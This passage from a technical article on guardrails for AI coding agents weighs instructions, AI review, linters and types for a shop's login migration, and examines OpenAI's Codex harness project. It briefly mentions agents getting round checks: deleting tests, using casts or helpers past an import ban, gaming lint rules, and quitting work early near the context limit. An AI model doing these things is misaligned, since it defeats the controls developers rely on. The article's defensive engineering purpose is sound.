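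    return new SignedInCustomer(await userFromNewDatabase(request));
  }
}
```

If an agent identifies the customer with `v1` and passes the result to `ordersFor`, the code doesn't compile, no matter which file it is in or how many helpers the result passes through. The compiler still accepts a cast, or an endpoint that never calls a function requiring a `SignedInCustomer`.

But the 40 old endpoints stop compiling too. The developers can convert them all at once, or they can keep a second function, `ordersForOldLogin`, until the migration ends. An agent could call that function from a new endpoint, so the shop would need an import ban to prevent that, which means the structural version may depend on the mechanical one during a migration.

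The next table gives plausible set-up times for the shop and the legitimate work that each version gets in the way of.

| Tier | Set-up | Legitimate work it gets in the way of |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 5 minutes | None |
| Judgement | Half an hour, mostly to try the criterion on past changes | Moving an old endpoint to another file, which can look like adding a new one |
| Mechanical | 1 hour | Splitting or renaming an old file, or writing a script that compares the two databases |
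| Structural | 3 days | Work on old endpoints until somebody converts them, and nightly jobs that run with no customer signed in |

### Questions that decide the tier

The choice of tier depends partly on whether the developers can state the rule exactly. A linter can't check "new endpoints use `v2`" directly, because it reads only the current code, which doesn't show when an endpoint was added. The import ban therefore enforces a slightly different rule, "files not on this list don't import `v1`", so an agent can still add an endpoint that uses `v1` to a listed file. A good way to test whether a rule is exact is to write down a few pieces of code that should pass and a few that should fail, and see whether two developers sort them the same way. If they disagree, a linter can't resolve the disagreement. *Guardrails for Agentic Development* also says that a guardrail should give a plain pass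 or fail, because agents respond unpredictably to comments such as "this could be cleaner".

Whether somebody can list a rule's exceptions matters more than how many there are. A linter can read the shop's list of 25 old files, even though it is long. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler wants her server code to use a logging component where an agent might write `console.log`, while her browser code should perhaps not log directly. Those exceptions depend on the folder, so a linter can handle them too. Exceptions that depend on the code's purpose need a reviewer. If the list keeps growing after the rule takes effect, the rule is probably wrong.

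The longer a rule stays unchanged, the more a team benefits from the work of setting it up. A developer can change an instruction in a minute, but changing a type affects every function that uses it. The shop's rule has a known end date, when the old database goes away, so three days of work is harder to justify for it than for a permanent rule about customers' data.

The other two questions are how often agents break the rule and what a violation costs. They belong together, because a rare but expensive mistake can justify more work than a frequent trivial one. Let *n* be the number of violations agents would write during the rule's remaining life. Let *m*₁ be the share that gets past the current control, *m*₂ the share that would get past the stronger one, and *L* the cost of each violation that gets through. Promotion pays for itself if the savings exceed the set-up cost *S* plus the cost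 *B* of legitimate work that the new control blocks:

*n* × (*m*₁ − *m*₂) × *L* > *S* + *B*

Suppose the migration has six months left and agents use `v1` in two new endpoints a month, so *n* is 12. The AI reviewer misses 30% of them, the import ban would miss 5%, and each missed endpoint takes three hours to convert. Moving from the reviewer to the ban saves 12 × 0.25 × 3 = 9 hours. If setting up the ban takes one hour and updating the list takes two, the move is clearly worthwhile.

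If the type would lower the miss rate from 5% to 1%, it would save 12 × 0.04 × 3 ≈ 1.4 hours but take three days (24 hours) of work. It is worth adding only if each missed violation takes more than 24 ÷ 0.48 = 50 hours to deal with. An endpoint on the wrong database doesn't take that long, but one that let strangers into customers' accounts easily could.

The calculation slightly overstates the work the type adds, because most of the three days goes into converting old endpoints, which the shop has to do anyway. It also leaves out the effect of copying. Each new endpoint on `v1` gives the next agent another example to follow, so early violations do more harm than late ones.

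### When to promote a rule

Some practitioners would turn every rule they can into an automated check. *Mechanical constraints for agents* recommends this "whenever possible", since written instructions can drift or go unread while a linter checks every build. INNOQ gives similar advice: "If you can tool it, tool it. If you can't, prompt it." Eldredge, in *Lint or Keep Quiet*, goes further and rules out any code review comment that could have been a lint rule. He argues that if the reviewer doesn't care enough to write the rule, it isn't fair to expect the author to care enough to change the code. Eldredge is writing about people, but his argument is stronger with agents because they can write most of the rule themselves.

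The benefit is harder to estimate. *Mechanical constraints for agents* calculates that 100 agents with three violations each would need 300 corrections, which good constraints could eliminate. The agent and violation counts are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the work of writing and maintaining the constraints.

A more common policy is to wait until a problem repeats. INNOQ recounts how Boris Cherny, who later created Claude Code, kept a spreadsheet of his code review comments at Meta. When he had made the same comment three or four times, he wrote a lint rule. Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* also recommends improving the controls whenever a problem happens multiple times. *The Constraint Escalation Ladder* (Phoenix, 2026) bases the response on how many times a mistake has appeared. The first time, a developer just fixes it. The second time, the team adds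 a type or a safe function. The third time, the team adds a lint rule that bans the old way and points to the new one.

Waiting for a mistake to recur saves a team from building controls for one-off mistakes. This suits mistakes that are easy to repair, such as a misnamed file, but not a leaked password or a deleted table, where even one occurrence is too many. The wait is also shorter with agents, because several working in parallel can make the same mistake three times in an afternoon, while a person might take months.

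The freeCodeCamp tech lead also promotes repeated comments, but only to a rules file that an AI reviewer reads. At the end of each review, the reviewer may suggest a new line for the file, and a person decides whether to add it. The lead reports that the burden of reviewing fell by 35% in the first month, but then says the time spent fell to almost a third of what it had been, which would be a much larger drop. Some of the lead's rules are exact enough for a linter, such as the ban on controllers (the code that receives requests) calling the database layer directly. A linter would cost less to run for that rule and wouldn't miss direct imports.

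*Constraints That Bite* argues that some rules should stay with a reviewer permanently, and gives the example of a 50-line limit on functions. The limit is meant to ensure that a reader can understand a function in one pass. But it would reject a 60-line function that is one clear sequence of steps and accept a 30-line function that does four unrelated things. An AI reviewer can judge directly whether a function is easy to understand. The article says such a reviewer catches 90% of violations, but it gives no measurement to support that figure.

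The evidence for the harm is better. For example, Böckeler's length limits led to long property lists. *Constraints That Bite* adds that people who run into a bad rule start suppressing warnings without reading them. A team that puts an untested rule straight into the merge gate, then overrides it to get a release out, gets into the habit of overriding.

The three policies conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters have different rules in mind. An import ban is exact, and few people would want a reviewer to enforce it permanently. Function length is only a proxy for readability, and repeated violations don't make it a better one. A team can still have the linter send functions of more than 50 lines to the AI reviewer without blocking them.

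The policies conflict when agents have broken an exact rule once. The choice should then depend on how much harm a second violation would do. The shop could reasonably add the import ban after an agent writes the first endpoint on `v1`, since adding it takes an hour and the surrounding code makes a repeat likely.

### Rival ladders

Advice to promote a rule to the strongest tier is ambiguous because people disagree about which tier that is, as these three rankings show.

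| Source | From weakest to strongest |
|---|---|
| *Constraints That Bite* | Written rule, AI review, deterministic tool |
| *Mechanical constraints for agents* | Documentation, rules loaded into the context, lint rules, compiler errors, structural tests |
| Phoenix | Lint rules, tests, checks at run time, safe library functions, types |

One ranking puts lint rules in a shared top level, another puts them in the middle and a third puts them last. Phoenix ranks controls by whether they stop invalid states from existing, and warns that agents learn to satisfy a lint rule without understanding its purpose. *Constraints That Bite* ranks controls by whether their verdict is certain, so it puts linters and type checkers on the same level. It also describes that level as having no false negatives, but both linters and type checkers can miss violations, as the helper that gets past the import ban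 shows.

*Mechanical constraints for agents* ranks structural tests above the compiler because they catch violations that individual rules don't cover. Their broader coverage doesn't make them harder to avoid, since an agent can delete a test but can't run code that doesn't compile.

Phoenix's ranking includes neither written instructions nor AI review, so it can't place a rule that only a reviewer can apply. It is more useful for choosing between a type and a linter. If every query must be limited to one customer's data, Phoenix would build that limit into a safe query function and use a linter to ban raw queries. The shop's ban on `ordersForOldLogin` works in the same way, which suggests keeping a linter to stop code from bypassing the safe function even after the rule has moved into it.

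### OpenAI's project, August 2025 to February 2026

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI gives the most detailed account of promoting rules routinely. Its project began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Codex, using GPT-5, generated the folder structure, the CI configuration and even the first AGENTS.md from a few templates. The engineers never wrote code themselves, so they had to get whatever they wanted through the agent.

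In an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says that for the first month and a half, working this way was ten times slower than writing the code by hand. When the agent failed at a task, the engineers asked what it was missing instead of telling it to try harder. They had it build that smaller piece, then returned to the original task. They also enabled the agent to start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and search its logs. Some runs then lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

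The team also set its architecture much earlier than a small team usually would. Each business area has six layers (types, configuration, data access, services, runtime and user interface), and code may depend on other layers in one direction only. Custom linters and structural tests enforce the layers. Authentication and other services that every area needs come in through a single interface called Providers, so an agent building an endpoint has one obvious place to get authentication, whereas the agent in the freeCodeCamp case had two. By the time of the interview in March 2026, the repository had about 500 packages, which Lopopolo says is excessive for seven people but makes sense if each directs dozens of agents.

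The team leaves the agent a lot of freedom within those boundaries. For example, the agent must check the shape of incoming data but can choose which library to use. Lopopolo accepts that the code doesn't always match people's taste, as long as it is correct, maintainable and readable for later agents.

Review comments, refactorings and user-reported bugs all become updates to the documents or the tools. If a document is not enough, the team will "promote the rule into code". In the interview, Lopopolo gives the example of a missing timeout that sets off an alert. He asks Codex to add the timeout and to update the reliability document so that every network call must have one. The team can then derive a test from the document or point a review agent at it. Agents also review the logs of the whole team's Codex sessions every day to identify information that an agent lacked.

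One of the interviewers objected that a rule which seems right after one incident may have exceptions nobody has considered. Lopopolo answered that his agents' prompts allow them to push back. The team learned to allow this after its author agent gave in to every comment from the AI reviewers and some changes never settled. It then told reviewers to lean towards merging and told author agents they could postpone or reject comments. An agent can push back on rules in documents and reviews but not on a linter, so exceptions deserve more thought before a rule becomes code.

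The rules didn't prevent all decline in code quality, because Codex copied uneven patterns along with good ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and couldn't keep up. They then wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared utilities instead of writing new helpers and never guessing the shape of data. Background agents now regularly search for code that breaks these principles, update a quality grade for each area and propose small refactorings. A person can review most of these refactorings in under a minute, after which they merge automatically.

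### What the OpenAI account can support

By February 2026 the repository had about a million lines of code and some 1,500 merged pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that the team built it in a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. Nobody built the same product by hand, or with agents but without the guardrails, so there is no comparison to support the estimate or show which controls mattered.

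The models also changed during the project. According to Latent Space, the team merged about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day at the end of December, and between five and ten in January, with GPT-5.2 and no other work on the repository. The previous four months of work on the harness may have allowed the new model to do so well. But if a new model can double the output by itself, the growth in output over the project is weak evidence of the linters' effect.

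The account comes from a company that sells the agent, as Böckeler noted soon after publication. Böckeler also found that the measures all served internal quality, and that the account had too little about verifying that the product did what it should. Lopopolo does describe agents that reproduce a bug, fix it and confirm the fix in the running application. In the interview he says that a person must also approve a basic test of the application before each release. He gives no defect counts in the account or the interview, so readers can't tell how well these checks work.

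The team's conditions were also unusual, because it started from scratch, had no limit on its use of the models, and built a desktop application that didn't need to be as reliable as a bank's servers. Böckeler doubts that a harness like this is always worth adding to an old codebase, and compares adding one to running a code analyser for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts. Lopopolo himself says that others shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment, and that nobody yet knows how such a system's architecture holds up over years.

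The approach isn't unique to OpenAI. zmNinjaNg's *Agent development model* describes how one maintainer directs agents working on an app for viewing security cameras, with no person reading most diffs line by line. In eight months the project had 2,313 commits and 14 reverts, or one revert for every 165 commits, and the maintainer recorded the lesson of each revert where agents read it first. Developers fix most bugs with a new commit rather than a revert, so the number of defects must be higher. The figures are also self-reported and come from a single project.

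The two accounts show that small teams can keep large, agent-written codebases working for months while turning mistakes into rules, but we can't tell from them whether a team with fewer rules would have done worse.

### Retiring rules

Some rules eventually become unnecessary. When the shop converts its last old endpoint, it can delete `auth/v1`, and agents can no longer import it. The same change should remove the instruction, the review criterion, and the import ban with its list of files. The `SignedInCustomer` type stays because it still keeps out requests from people who haven't signed in.

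Most rules have no such date, so somebody has to review them. The freeCodeCamp tech lead admits the team hasn't been disciplined about pruning its rules files. Phoenix suggests a review every two weeks and would consider removing a lint rule that hasn't fired for four weeks. He would also delete a rule that a newer type makes redundant. If a mistake keeps recurring despite its rule, he would replace the rule with a stronger control.

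Four weeks without a reported violation are weak evidence in a small team. If agents break a rule in 1% of changes and the team makes 100 changes in that time, the chance of seeing no violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. With 300 changes, it is 5%. The rule may also have stopped working, for instance because someone renamed the folder it covers. A developer can check this by deliberately breaking the rule. Even a working rule that never catches a violation may be worth keeping if it runs in milliseconds and guards against a serious problem.

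Better models make some controls unnecessary. An engineer at Anthropic gives an example from a harness for building whole applications, in which one agent planned, another wrote the code and a third evaluated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when it judged that its context window was nearly full, so an earlier harness regularly started a fresh session and handed over notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer removed the session resets. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into short stages. The evaluator remained useful for tasks near the limit of what the model could do, but wasted money on easier ones.

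He had first tried to simplify by removing many parts at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which part had mattered. He then removed one part at a time and looked at the effect. A team can do the same with its instruction file by deleting a line, running some typical tasks several times and putting the line back if the results get worse.

This works best for controls that make up for a weakness in the model, such as a reminder to run the tests. A rule that records a decision is different, because no model, however capable, can determine that the shop has chosen `v2` unless somebody states it or the code makes it clear. Lopopolo draws a related distinction in the interview. He expects tests and other guardrails in the codebase to last, because running tests is good practice with any model, but thinks a separate program built around Codex to restrict its output is more likely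 to be discarded.

Böckeler asks which instructions a team can delete once it trusts its checks. The answer depends on how much work the agent has to redo when a check fails. With the import ban in place, an agent that hasn't read the shop's instruction will write an endpoint on `v1`, see the error and change a few lines, so the instruction saves little work. If `v2` needed a different design for the whole endpoint, the agent would have to start again, and the instruction would be worth keeping in the context.

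A new model can also create the need for a new rule. Lopopolo's team had relied on Codex waiting for slow builds. After GPT-5.3 arrived along with the ability to run commands in the background, the agent became less likely to wait. The team tried several build tools in a week until the build took less than a minute, and has kept one minute as the limit since.
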